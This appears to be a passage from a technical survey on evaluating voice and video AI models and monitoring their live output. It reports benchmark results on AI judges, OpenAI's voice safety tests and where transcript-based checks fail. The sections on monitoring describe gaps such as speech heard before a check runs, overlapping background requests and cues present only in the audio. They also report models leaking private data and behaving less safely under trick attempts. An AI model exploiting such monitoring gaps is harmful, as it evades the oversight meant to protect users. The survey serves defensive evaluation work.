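| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.1 | 86.0 | 54.5 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.7 | 83.1 | 53.0 | 79.4 |
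| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 55.9 | 49.2 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 47.1 | 54.1 | 51.1 | 48.4 |
| People (median) | 63.0 | – | 90.0 | – |

Gemini 3 Pro scored 91 percent at telling two recordings apart when it had both, but only 65.3 percent when it had one. Some gap is normal, because two recordings contain more evidence than one. But under the standard model of signal detection, an unbiased judge that scores 65.3 percent with one recording should score about 71 percent with two, so the extra evidence explains only a small part of the gap.

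Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as a typical listener on the single-turn recordings, so that result doesn't show that the AI judges were worse than people. The median human score was 63 percent, so many of these recordings were evidently hard to interpret. Individual listeners scored between 54 and 100 percent, and the perfect score came from one of the paper's authors, who judged only 25 items.

The multi-turn result is much stronger evidence against the AI judges. Every human listener scored between 87.5 and 93.9 percent, while every AI judge scored near 50 percent in the pairwise format.

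The audit varies how the user speaks but not the tone of the generated replies. The two replies in each item also contain different words, so a judge could get every item right by recognising the user's emotion and choosing the more suitable text. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the judge can tell when comforting words are spoken in a bored or mocking voice.

### Why a verdict is wrong

To find out where the judges fail, Miller and colleagues asked them three questions about each item. In the perception probe (P), the judge identifies the emotion the user expressed. In the response-mapping probe (O), the judge is given the emotion in writing and chooses the reply that suits it. The third question is the ordinary pairwise judgment (J). Each answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

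| P | O | J | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | The judge didn't recognise the emotion |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | It recognised the emotion but didn't know which reply suited it |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | It could do both steps but didn't combine them |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | It reached the right verdict by luck or a shortcut |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | It succeeded at every stage |

On single-turn items where Gemini 3 Pro passed both probes, it gave the wrong verdict 26 percent of the time. A judge that ignored the emotion at the last step would be wrong about 50 percent of the time, so Gemini 3 Pro seems to have used the emotion it recognised in some cases, but not reliably. GPT-4o more often failed to recognise the emotion at the first step. It answered all three questions correctly on only 37 percent of items.

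On the multi-turn task, even the best judge answered all three probes correctly on only 31 percent of items. The perception probe is strict on this task because the judge must name the user's emotion at every turn.

The audit used synthetic recordings, which could have made the emotions unnatural. But when the researchers repeated the single-turn test with human recordings, each judge showed nearly the same mix of failures.

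### Judges that pass every clip

Some AI judges don't distinguish good speech from bad at all. In *Beyond Naturalness*, Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026) used 860 synthetic utterances to test judges on ten aspects of speech, including pronunciation, intonation, emotion and consistency of voice. They deliberately inserted faults, such as a euphoric voice announcing the death of a beloved dog. Three linguists labelled every clip, and the final set for each aspect was half faulty and half clean.

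When prompted to score each aspect separately, Qwen3-Omni and Step-Audio 2 Mini gave every clip the top score on nearly every aspect. Because these scores don't vary, their correlation with the linguists' labels is undefined. A judge that always gives the top score is right half the time on this balanced set. If 2 percent of a voice system's clips had faults, the same judge would be right 98 percent of the time but miss every fault.

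Gemini 3.5 Flash was the best of the four judges, but its results depended on the prompt. The table shows its correlation with the linguists' labels when it also had the transcript.

| Fault | All ten aspects in one prompt | One aspect per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sounds in a word | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Stress on the wrong syllable | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Unsuitable emotion | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Change of speaker | 0.18 | 0.29 |
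| Wrong intonation | Same score for all | Same score for all |

Asking the AI judge about one aspect at a time seemed to help with emotion and speaker changes but not with word errors. The emotion figures are imprecise because they come from only 46 clips.

Networks that predict listeners' ratings missed different faults from the AI judges. They responded to glitches and often to unsuitable speed, but none reliably detected wrong sounds, misplaced syllable stress or badly placed phrase breaks. One tended to give better scores to clips in which the speaker changed. A developer therefore can't assume that adding a rating predictor will catch every fault that a judge misses. Most of the inserted faults were fairly obvious, so Bamgbose and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on how well these tools would detect natural faults.

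### Putting the tone into words

Text models judge text better than audio models judge sound, so one possible solution is to describe the sound in writing first. *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with judging raw audio directly, using spoken conversations. The AI judges' scores on non-verbal cues, such as background sounds, had almost no correlation with people's scores when the judges received raw audio, but the correlation often exceeded 0.85 when they received transcripts with notes such as "[laughs]".

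Judging speech from written descriptions works only if the descriptions are accurate. In *AEQ-Bench*, Luo, Yao and colleagues (2026) had an audio model, Qwen3-Omni, describe spoken replies in writing for a judge that scored how supportive the replies sounded. The descriptions were too positive, often calling flat machine speech gentle and empathetic. When the researchers asked for objective descriptions instead, the judge's scores moved closer to people's but tended to be too low. They concluded that written descriptions can't replace the audio.

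When the judge was given only the audio, its scores on a five-point scale put the voice systems in roughly the right order but were consistent with people's judgements only 43 percent of the time.

Results on a coarser three-point scale looked much better. GPT-4o agreed with people on 88.7 percent of comparisons of delivery, slightly more than the 86.5 percent on which two people agreed with each other. But the rule for agreement was generous, because it counted a tie from one rater and a one-point difference from the other. Two raters choosing scores at random would agree about 63 percent of the time under that rule.

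In *ParaS2S*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) tried to make the descriptions more reliable by extracting words and tone separately. A speech recogniser transcribes the user and the reply. Other models estimate the user's age, gender, emotion and sarcasm, and another describes the tone of the reply. A text model then scores how well the reply suits the user.

The models that analyse the user's voice must not infer emotion from the words, so Yang and colleagues trained them on the same sentences spoken in different styles. "I just bumped into my ex" might sound surprised in one recording and sad in another, and a model that uses only the words can't label both correctly.

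The table shows how closely different versions of the judge matched human scores. In the second and third rows, the text model received the true labels for the user's voice instead of estimates.

| What the judge received | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Both recordings (gpt-audio) | 0.618 |
| Transcripts and true labels for the user | 0.757 |
| The same, plus a description of the reply's tone | 0.776 |
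| The same, but with estimated labels for the user | 0.723 |
| The same, without the special training | 0.701 |

The fair comparison is between 0.723 and 0.618, because gpt-audio didn't receive the true labels. Separating words from tone clearly helped, but the description of the reply's tone added only 0.019 to the correlation. Most of the judge's success came from checking whether the reply's words suited the user's state, so this test provides little evidence that the judge can detect poor delivery.

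A judge can also rank systems well but give them scores that are too high or too low. On prompts that tested emotion, the version with true labels gave three real voice systems average scores of 3.5 to 3.7 out of 5, while people gave them 2.4 to 2.7. It still ranked all eight systems in the study in nearly the same order as people did. A developer could use such a judge to compare two systems, but not to decide whether either one is good enough to release.

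### Where model judges work well

AI judges do better when they are told exactly what to check. In *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles*, Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave four voice systems 20 sentences with detailed instructions on delivery, such as which words to stress or where to sob. The judge received the same instructions and rated how well each of the 80 recordings followed them on a scale from 1 to 5.

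Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores had an average correlation of 0.640 with each human rater's, compared with 0.596 between pairs of human raters. GPT-4o reached only 0.355, so one model's success as a judge doesn't mean another will do as well. Each Gemini score combined five answers, which reduces random error, whereas each person rated a recording once. The result shows that Gemini can stand in for a typical rater on this task, but it doesn't show that Gemini detects more in the recordings than people do.

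In a role-playing task where no instruction specified the style, Gemini also agreed with human raters as closely as they agreed with one another. That was a low standard, because the correlation between people's ratings was only 0.253. Chiang and colleagues warn against extending their conclusion about speaking styles to speech in general.

Model judges can also be useful for ranking whole systems. In *AudioJudge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) collected 508 human judgments on 13 voice systems and compared the resulting ranking with rankings by model judges. They got the best match, a rank correlation of 0.91, by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash separate prompts about words, tone and sound quality and taking the majority verdict for each comparison. With a single prompt, the correlation was 0.85.

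Judgments of individual clips were much weaker. The table shows how often GPT-4o's audio model correctly answered each of four two-choice questions. The improved prompt joined the clips into one recording and included four solved examples.

| Question | Basic prompt | Improved prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the pronunciations match? | 46.0 | 66.5 | 69.5 |
| Which clip is faster? | 46.9 | 55.3 | 77.8 |
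| Is it the same speaker? | 61.5 | 70.0 | 83.0 |
| Which clip sounds more natural? | 70.5 | 71.0 | 71.0 |

A weak judge of clips can still rank systems well because random errors tend to cancel out. Suppose system A is better than system B in every comparison, but the judge picks the right one only 60 percent of the time. Over 100 independent comparisons, the judge has about a 97 percent chance of favoring A in the majority. The same judge would be too unreliable to decide which individual replies to block, since it would get 40 percent of them wrong.

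Averaging doesn't remove errors that always go in the same direction. For 49 percent of pairs in the speed test, GPT-4o chose whichever clip came second, even when the order was swapped. Judging each pair in both orders and combining the two verdicts can correct for this bias.

A preference for length is harder to correct because it may be partly justified. In MTalk-Bench, people chose the longer reply 12.9 percentage points more often than the shorter one. Among model judges, the gap was 17.3 points for Qwen-Omni-Turbo and 14.2 for GPT-4o Realtime, but only 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. MTalk-Bench describes this bias as stronger in model judges than in people, but its figures show a weaker bias in Gemini.

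### Judging physics in video

A video judge has to notice events that may last a fraction of a second. *PhysicsLens* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open vision-language models on 439 generated robot videos that people had rated for physical plausibility. When simply asked whether a video was plausible, many of the models were close to chance. Their AUCs on ordinary prompts ranged from 0.45 to 0.63, where 0.5 is chance.

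Most of the judges did better with a more specific question, which listed errors to look for, such as objects that vanish, float or pass through one another, and came with instructions to ignore whether the robot had completed its task. The AUC of the best judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, rose from 0.55 to 0.75 on ordinary prompts, while Mistral-Small's stayed at 0.53.

The other improvement came from measuring the video directly. Software tracked points on objects and recorded their speed, acceleration and whether they disappeared mid-frame. Adding these measurements to a single judge's answers raised the average AUC for detecting violations from 0.58 to 0.72. But the measurements alone reached 0.70, so the judge contributed little. The full system, which combined all ten models with the measurements, reached 0.72 for plausibility and 0.81 for task completion.

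A simple score can match an AI judge without using the video. Milkey and colleagues scored each clip by the average human rating of the model that generated it. On the 119 videos whose prompts specified a hidden property, such as tea as thick as molasses, this score reached an AUC of 0.72 for plausibility, compared with 0.71 for the full system.

For example, suppose 80 of 100 videos from generator A are plausible, but only 20 of 100 from generator B are. Giving every A video the same high score and every B video the same low score produces an AUC of 0.80. But these scores can't separate plausible from implausible videos by the same generator, so the AUC within each generator is 0.5. The full system reached 0.67 within generators, which shows that it used some information from the videos beyond which generator made them.

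There is less evidence that the judges can check the hidden property itself. The tea might pour smoothly and look realistic but flow like water. People rated 47 of the videos with hidden properties as plausible, but 34 of those didn't show the property. The ten judges averaged an AUC of 0.57 at detecting whether a video showed the property. Adding the measured signals raised the AUC to 0.70, but the signals alone reached 0.69, and predictions based only on which model generated the video reached 0.68.

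Training a judge for the task can help. For *RoboJudge*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2026) had people rate 800 generated videos of robots and human hands, separately for physics and for following the instruction. They then tested 29 existing judges. GPT-5.5's physics scores had a correlation of 0.49 with people's, and judges designed for video reached at most 0.42. One of the video judges marked a robot's task as complete although the refrigerator door had stayed closed.

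The researchers trained a small open model on about 12,000 other videos with human-checked scores, which raised its overall correlation from 0.40 to 0.72. The best existing judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 0.63. The training videos came from 14 generators, including all ten in the test, so the model may have partly learned which generators are good. But it also improved on two outside benchmarks, which suggests this doesn't fully explain the gain.

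Untrained judges can be fairly accurate on a narrower question, such as whether a video follows a new prompt introduced partway through. In *Residual Guidance for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation* (2026), three judges each agreed with a human annotator on this question for 84 or 85 percent of 200 videos.

The judges agreed with one another more often than with the annotator, in 91 to 93 percent of cases. If their disagreements with the annotator had been independent, they would have agreed with one another about 74 percent of the time, so they must have differed from the annotator on many of the same videos. The annotator could have been wrong about some of those, but agreement among judges isn't a substitute for checking them against people.

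### Validating a judge before use

These results suggest a procedure that a developer can follow before relying on a judge.

1. Define one question and one use. "Does the tone suit the caller?" is easier to validate than "Is this a good reply?" A judge that will rank systems needs a test on systems, and one that will flag individual clips needs a test on clips.

2. Collect human labels without revealing which model made each clip. At least two people should label each one, because their agreement shows how well any judge could be expected to do. If they barely agree, the question or the clips need work before the judge does.

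3. Include enough faulty clips. If 2 percent of a system's output is faulty, a random sample of 200 clips will contain about four faults, which is too few to measure how many the judge misses. The developer can add known faults, but should estimate the false-alarm rate on ordinary output.

4. Test matched pairs that differ only in the feature of interest. To test whether a judge detects poor delivery, keep the user's recording and the words of the reply fixed, and change only the tone of the reply. For video, compare a clip with a copy in which an object briefly disappears.

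5. Take the evidence away. Run a speech judge on the transcript alone and a video judge on the prompt alone. If the score hardly changes, the judge isn't using the recording. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work in which several audio models kept much of their score without any audio. It also audits judges for copying measurements or reference labels from the prompt, so a test prompt shouldn't contain hints that will be missing in real use.

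6. Swap the order of the clips in every comparison. *BabelJudge* (2026) found that a small text judge, Qwen2.5-7B, had an order consistency of only 48 percent in Swahili. Accuracy alone made the judge look more reliable than it was.

7. Compare the judge with simple rules, such as passing every clip or using the generator's average rating. Results within each generator should appear separately. For yes-or-no labels, Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

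   κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If people pass 95 percent of clips and the judge passes all of them, the observed agreement and the chance agreement are both 95 percent, so kappa is zero.

8. Set the pass mark in advance and apply it to clips that played no part in writing the prompt. The uncertainty matters too. If a judge is right on 170 of 200 clips, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 90 percent. Results for each type of fault will be less certain still.

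9. Repeat the test whenever the judge, the prompt or the way of sampling frames changes. In *VGI-Bench* (2026), a video judge built on Gemini 3 Flash had an AUC of 0.80 against human labels. With GPT-5 mini in its place the AUC was 0.69, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 it was 0.48, slightly worse than chance. Sampling frames at a fixed rate lowered the Gemini version to 0.77. If developers use the judge's score as a training reward, they also need new human labels as training proceeds.

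## Monitoring live voice and video output

A live voice assistant is already speaking while its checks run. The easiest way to check it is to transcribe the conversation and reuse the classifiers that companies built for chatbots. This works well when the danger is in the words, but it can't detect danger that is only in the sound, and it may act after the user has already heard the harmful speech.

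### One spoken reply, check by check

If someone asks a voice assistant which cleaning products they can mix, and it starts to recommend a pair that gives off toxic gas, a safety system with the parts OpenAI described has several chances to stop the answer.

1. A speech recogniser transcribes the question. On OpenAI's developer platform, this is a separate model from the one that replies, and OpenAI warns that its transcript may differ from what the voice model heard.

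2. A text classifier reads the transcript. For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI blocked the reply at this stage if the user had asked for erotic or violent speech.

3. The voice model generates its reply, and the text classifier checks a transcript of that too.

4. Audio classifiers check the sound itself. GPT-4o had one that compared the voice with the chosen preset, and filters that blocked music.

5. If a check raises an alarm, the system intervenes. GPT-Live's system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show sources of help as text or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation.

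Only the fourth step uses the sound directly, and GPT-4o's audio classifiers each checked for one known fault. Neither that step nor the classifiers would react to a mocking tone or to the age of the person asking.

The transcript of the user's question is also less dependable than a typed message. OpenAI's developer guide *Building Voice Agents* calls it "a rough guide to what the user said" and notes that it can arrive after the reply has begun. If the speech recogniser transcribes "bleach" as "beach", the text classifier receives a harmless question, while the voice model works from the audio and may have picked up the real one. Developers can hold back each reply until the question has passed a check, but this makes every turn slower.

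The saved record can also have gaps. If a user interrupts a reply, the software described in the guide keeps no final transcript of it, and by default doesn't store audio in the conversation history. An auditor who searched that history for unsafe replies could miss the ones that users interrupted, perhaps because the content upset them.

### Text tests for a speaking model

OpenAI argued for reusing text tools when it released GPT-4o. It had many safety tests for text models, so it used a text-to-speech system to read the questions aloud. GPT-4o answered in speech, and a text classifier scored a transcript of the answer. OpenAI judged the sound only in tests about the audio itself, such as voice cloning.

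GPT-4o scored nearly the same on text and speech. It avoided unsafe output in 95 percent of text tests and 93 percent of spoken ones, and avoided unnecessary refusals in 81 and 82 percent respectively. OpenAI concluded that the model's training to refuse harmful text requests had carried over to speech. This is a good reason to keep the text tools, because instructions for a weapon are dangerous however they are spoken, and a classifier can recognise them from the words.

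OpenAI also listed this method's limitations. The text-to-speech system can misread a question, especially one with equations or code, so an apparent failure of the model may be a fault in the test. Synthetic questions may not resemble those of real users, who differ in intonation and mood, speak over one another and have background noise. A transcript of the answer also leaves out stray sounds and changes in voice.

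OpenAI's testers saw GPT-4o's safety behaviour weaken when the audio was poor, when there was background noise or an echo, and when someone interrupted the model. OpenAI called this evidence anecdotal, but a test with clean synthetic questions couldn't have revealed the problem. OpenAI also tested 27 English-language voices from many countries, and the model's safety behaviour didn't change with the voice. It described those speakers by country and gender but not by age.

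For political persuasion, OpenAI measured how GPT-4o's speech affected people's opinions. More than 3,800 survey participants in the United States either heard its audio clips or talked with it. The AI's clips shifted opinions 78 percent as much as clips by humans, and its conversations 65 percent as much as human ones. A week later, the effect had almost disappeared. This kind of test measures the combined effect of words and delivery, so it can't show whether a more urgent or wounded tone would have changed more minds.

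### What the GPT-Live tests disclose

OpenAI added two sets of voice tests for GPT-Live in July 2026. The first used recordings from users who had agreed to share them. The second used difficult requests that OpenAI generated from its safety policies and converted to speech. The table shows what share of replies were acceptable for GPT-Live-1 and for Advanced Voice Mode (AVM), the system it replaced.

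| Category | AVM, real users | GPT-Live-1, real users | AVM, synthetic | GPT-Live-1, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
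| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

OpenAI chose difficult cases, so these aren't failure rates for ordinary use. It built the real-user set around conversations that AVM had handled less than ideally, so a new model that was no safer overall would probably still do better than AVM on that set. The drop in failures on illicit behaviour, from 26 in 100 to three, seems too large for this selection to explain fully, and the drop is similar in the synthetic set.

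Results on the two sets differ for emotional reliance, which is when a user comes to depend on the assistant for emotional support. GPT-Live-1 improved from 0.72 to 0.91 on synthetic requests but fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on real ones. OpenAI reports that the fall isn't statistically significant and that the real recordings include more ambiguous situations, longer histories and users who keep pressing the model. Emotional reliance tends to build up over many conversations, so a synthetic request written from a policy may be a poor test of it.

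The system card doesn't specify whether a person or model judged the sound of the replies. For the real-user set, it describes transcribing the audio, generating the model's response and evaluating that response for safety. This leaves open whether GPT-Live received the recording or only the transcript, and whether the grader received the spoken reply or only its words. OpenAI calls the tests "audio-native" in its launch announcement, which suggests that the model received the recordings. But all the categories concern content and there is no score for tone, so a reply to a distressed caller could pass even if the right words were spoken in a bored voice.

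The human testers who worked with the live checks switched off also tried childlike voices and distorted sound. The card reports that later rounds confirmed the fixes were robust, but it gives no scores for these tests and no figures for how quickly the live checks act or how often they miss something. At least part of the system works on text, since Uberti and Malkani describe safety software that relies on messages inferred from partial transcripts.

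Since July 31, OpenAI has added an inaudible watermark to supported GPT-Live audio, and people can check for it with a public tool. The watermark helps to trace a recording afterwards but doesn't stop anyone from hearing it. In September, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) announced that outside developers could use the model with custom voices and over the telephone. Phone calls often have the low-quality sound that testers linked to weaker safety in GPT-4o, though this doesn't show that GPT-Live has the same weakness.

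The July results also come from an older version. GPT-Live-1.1 has powered voice for ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers since October 15, according to the Chinese news report *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (凤凰网, 2026). OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for GPT-Live-1.1.

### How much the listener hears first

A check on a growing transcript cannot run until some text appears, and the user may hear speech in the meantime. In the software described in OpenAI's developer guide, the check runs after every 100 characters by default and again when the transcript is complete. According to the guide, this often stops unsafe speech before the user hears it, because generating the text usually takes less time than speaking it.

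The size of that head start decides how well the check works. If a reply is unsafe from its first word, the listener hears roughly this many seconds of it:

speech heard = n/g + d − b

Here n is the number of characters between checks, g is the number of characters the model generates per second, d is the time needed to run the check and stop the sound, and b is how many seconds the text is ahead of the sound at the start. Speech at 150 words per minute is about 15 characters per second, including spaces. The table assumes this speaking rate, with d = 0.6 seconds and b = 0.3 seconds.

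| Text generated at | Check runs | Speech heard | Words heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × speaking speed | Every 100 characters | 2.0 s | 5 |
| 4 × speaking speed | At the end of a 30-second reply | 7.8 s | About 20 |
| Speaking speed | Every 100 characters | 7.0 s | 17 |
| Speaking speed | Every 20 characters | 1.6 s | 4 |
| Speaking speed | At the end of a 30-second reply | All of it | 75 |

When the text is generated well ahead of the audio, unsafe content can reach the listener only in the opening of the reply. The second check, at 200 characters, would stop the audio after 3.6 seconds, when the listener has heard about 55 characters, so the listener would never hear anything unsafe in the second hundred characters.

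If a model generates speech only as fast as it plays, users can hear any part of the reply before it is checked. An unsafe phrase that begins just after one check won't be caught until the next, almost seven seconds later. Full-duplex models may work at close to this speed. They decide many times per second whether to keep talking, and they can't prepare much speech in advance because the user might say something that changes the reply. OpenAI's guide covers turn-based models, so its assurance about timing may not apply to GPT-Live.

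More frequent checks shorten the delay, but each one is based on less text. After about 20 characters, a transcript might read "The safest way to kill", and the next word might be "weeds". A strict classifier would cut off a gardening tip, while a lenient one would let the speech continue and lose the advantage of checking early. Holding the audio back for two seconds would give the check more time, but a wait that long before every reply would spoil the conversation.

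The right alarm threshold also depends on the intervention. Steering the model towards a safer sentence does little harm if the alarm is false, so a developer can set a low threshold for it. Ending a call with someone in distress because of a false alarm could do real harm, so it needs stronger evidence, which takes longer to collect.

### The same request in a child's voice

A faster check doesn't help if the transcript contains no sign of a problem. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether voice models apply the same standards in speech as in text. In the first of its two tiers, the words are the problem, so the transcript is enough. In the second, the words are harmless and only the sound shows that the usual answer would be unsuitable.

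Results in the first tier are less consistent than OpenAI's near-equal scores. When asked to reveal or handle structured private data such as credentials, Gemini 3 Pro leaked it in 24 percent of text tests and 78 percent of tests with clear audio. But under attempts to trick them into unsafe answers, the models did worse in text than in speech, because their written unsafe answers were longer and more detailed. Good results in one area of safety therefore don't guarantee that the training carries over in another.

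In the second tier, a child might ask how to replace a ceiling light bulb, or someone with slurred speech might ask how to start a car and drive away. The researchers generated the voices and checked that every request was acceptable from an adult in a neutral setting. They then counted how often the model simply answered, and how often it acknowledged the voice cue with a warning or a refusal. The table shows the results for requests in a child's voice.

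| Model | Simply answered | Acknowledged the child |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.2% | 0.5% |
| MiMo-Audio, with written reasoning | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni, with written reasoning | 81.0% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 39.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.8% | 49.3% |
| Text reference | 7.5% | 92.5% |

For the text reference, text models received the same requests with a written note such as "The speaker is a child". They acknowledged the child in 92.5 percent of cases, so they had learned the norm of acknowledging a child speaker. The best voice model did so at about half that rate.

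The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the reference is the safest result from three text models, not the score of a voice model given text instead of sound. A written note also draws attention to the child's age, whereas a listener has to notice it. But when Wang and colleagues asked the voice models directly about the same recordings, most recognised the cues much more often than they acted on them, especially the cues related to children, so a failure to hear the child doesn't explain most of the gap.

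Results varied by type of cue. Gemini 3 Pro acknowledged slurred or otherwise impaired speech in 76 percent of cases but emotional states such as agitation in only 16 percent. GPT-4o-Audio never acknowledged a child's voice in the background. Most of the audio was synthetic and the cues were deliberately obvious, so models might do worse with real speakers.

### A failure to use what the model hears

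These failures concern the model's input. In the child-voice test, a transcript of the reply shows exactly what the model said, but the reply is wrong because of who asked, and that information is in the user's recording. A flat or mocking delivery, by contrast, is a fault in the sound of the reply, so an evaluator has to listen to the reply to find it.

A monitor that reads only transcripts can also miss that a speaker is a child, because it never receives the voice. The model does receive it, but often fails to use it. Suppose 1,000 people, 50 of them children, ask the same question about sharpening a kitchen knife. The monitor gets 1,000 identical transcripts, so it can either flag all of them, with 950 false alarms, or flag none and miss all 50 children. A better text classifier can't distinguish identical transcripts, but in practice children may phrase their questions differently, which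 could help it identify them.

Overlapping voices create a similar gap. In another test, one speaker makes a harmless request while a second speaker makes an unsafe one in the background. In 47 to 78 percent of the overlapping recordings that models answered unsafely, the model would have handled the unsafe request safely if it had been played alone. If the recogniser transcribed only the louder speaker, the monitor would have no record of the second request.

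One remedy is to give the text tools a description of the sound. A classifier could estimate whether the speaker is a child and add a note to the transcript, making it similar to the text reference. The note would have to be accurate, and producing it means inferring personal traits from people's voices. VoxSafeBench counts such inferences as a privacy risk when a model makes them about sensitive attributes. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to guess traits that can't be determined from a voice, such as intelligence, and to hedge about those that can, such as accent. In VoxSafeBench, GPT-4o-Audio was the model most likely to refuse such guesses and the only one that never acknowledged a child's voice. The benchmark doesn't establish a link between the two, but developers who discourage a model from drawing conclusions about speakers should check whether it also ignores signs that a speaker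 is a child.

The other remedy is to train the voice model to use the cue. *ParaBridge* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a study from some of the same researchers, started with a short reminder telling Qwen3-Omni, with written reasoning turned on, to pay attention to how the user speaks as well as to the words. This helped, but a reminder competes with a product's other instructions and can lose its effect in a long conversation. The researchers therefore trained the model to behave as if the reminder were always there.

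In each training step, the model answers a recording without the reminder. The software then calculates two sets of probabilities for every token of that answer, p without the reminder and q with it, and penalizes the difference between them:

difference = ½·KL(p‖m) + ½·KL(q‖m), with m = (p + q)/2

KL measures the distance between distributions, as in the analysis of video drift. Suppose the next token could start either a plain answer or a caution. The model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 without the reminder, and 0.4 and 0.6 with it. The difference is about 0.15, and training lowers it mainly by making the caution more likely when there is no reminder. The method needs no human labels because the reminded version of the model acts as the teacher.

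The table shows how often the model acknowledged each cue.

| Cue | Original model | With reminder | After training, no reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child speaking | 6.1% | 17.1% | 18.4% |
| Child in the background | 0.0% | 45.8% | 58.6% |
| Emotion | 0.0% | 29.4% | 55.6% |
| Impaired speech | 8.0% | 13.2% | 14.9% |
| Average of six tasks | 14.6% | 29.0% | 40.3% |

The model's score stayed at 53 percent on a separate multiple-choice test of whether it could recognise such cues. It got much better at acting on the cues without getting better at detecting them, which supports the view that perception wasn't the main obstacle. Its performance on emotional cues improved even though the 1,000 training examples covered only children.

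But the trained model still missed the child speaking in more than 80 percent of cases, so a monitor is still needed after this kind of training. The absolute figures depend on the test setup. In the original VoxSafeBench results, the same model acknowledged a child's voice in 18.5 percent of cases, about three times the 6.1 percent measured here.

### Checking video

A safety system for a video generator can check at least the prompt, the frames and the soundtrack. A text classifier can reject an obviously harmful prompt before generation starts, with almost no compute. But a harmless prompt can produce a harmful clip, so the provider can also run an image classifier on individual frames, transcribe the speech and check other sounds separately.

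If the user receives a finished clip, the provider can run all these checks before releasing it. Processing time still costs money, so a developer may check only a sample of frames. At 24 frames per second, checking one frame per second would miss a quarter-second image three times out of four. Checking every frame removes that gap but adds false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless frame in 1,000, independently each time, it would flag about 1 percent of harmless ten-second clips when it checks ten frames, and 21 percent when it checks all 240. The real increase would be smaller, since neighbouring frames look alike and tend to get the same result. Requiring two flagged frames in a row would also reduce false alarms, but it would miss a single-frame flash.

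A classifier can recognize some harmful content only from several frames in order. For example, a single frame of a hand on someone's shoulder at the top of a staircase could come from a push or from an attempt to steady them.

Checking audio and video separately can miss harm that arises only from their combination. For example, a clip might show a well-known election official at a desk while a voice falsely announces that polling stations will close at three o'clock. The frames look ordinary, and the announcement could be true of a different election. To detect the problem, a check has to process both together and have access to the correct closing time.

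VoxSafeBench includes a similar test that uses only sound. Models had to decide whether recordings were suitable, including a physics explanation with sexual sounds in the background. A transcript of that recording would show only an ordinary physics lesson. The best voice model, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 66 percent of these yes-or-no questions correctly, and GPT-4o-Audio answered only 40 percent correctly. Text models that received a written description of the background got every answer right. An audio model added to a video check may therefore not connect the speech with the sounds behind it.

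Live video also has the timing problem. If a generated scene runs at 24 frames per second and a check takes a fifth of a second, about five frames reach the viewer before the system can stop the video. The system can hold back frames until the check is complete, but the user then waits longer to see the effect of a key press. GPT-Live provides no evidence of how well such checks work in practice, because it launched without support for video or screen sharing. In OpenAI's older voice modes, that feature sends video from the user's camera or screen to the model and doesn't generate video.

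### Written reasoning and internal activations

Many text models and some voice models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can search that reasoning for signs of trouble. In the child-voice test, Qwen3-Omni acknowledged the child in 18.5 percent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 0.5 percent when it didn't. For a child in the background, the figures were 49.3 and 0.5 percent. Writing out its reasoning evidently made the model more likely to use what it had heard.

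Reasoning didn't make the models safer in every test. When people tried to trick them into unsafe answers, the reasoning versions behaved less safely than the standard ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that once the reasoning goes wrong, the model follows it to a more harmful conclusion.

These results measure only the final answers, so they don't show how well a monitor would do by reading the reasoning. That depends on why the model failed in the other 81 percent of child-voice cases. A monitor could catch the contradiction if the reasoning mentioned the child but the answer didn't take the child into account. If the reasoning never mentioned the child, reading it would add nothing to the transcript. Before relying on this method, a developer could check how many failed replies fall into each group.

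In live speech, a full-duplex model also doesn't have time to write a paragraph of reasoning before each decision to speak or pause. The text that Moshi generates before its sound contains only the words it is about to say. GPT-Live passes harder questions to another model, which at the higher settings is a reasoning version of GPT-5.5. A monitor could read that model's reasoning about a chemistry question, for example, but couldn't learn from it why GPT-Live interrupted the user or chose a particular tone.

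A video model that generates by denoising latents produces no written reasoning. In some systems, a language model first plans the scene or expands the prompt, and a monitor can read the resulting text. But this text describes the intended scene, and the finished video may differ.

Internal activations are a more promising source of evidence for both voice and video models, because every network has them. The progress probes for robots would be fast enough for live speech, and researchers have begun to look for physical quantities in the activations of video models. A probe that measures an object's speed wouldn't detect prohibited content, however, so a safety monitor would need probes trained to do that.

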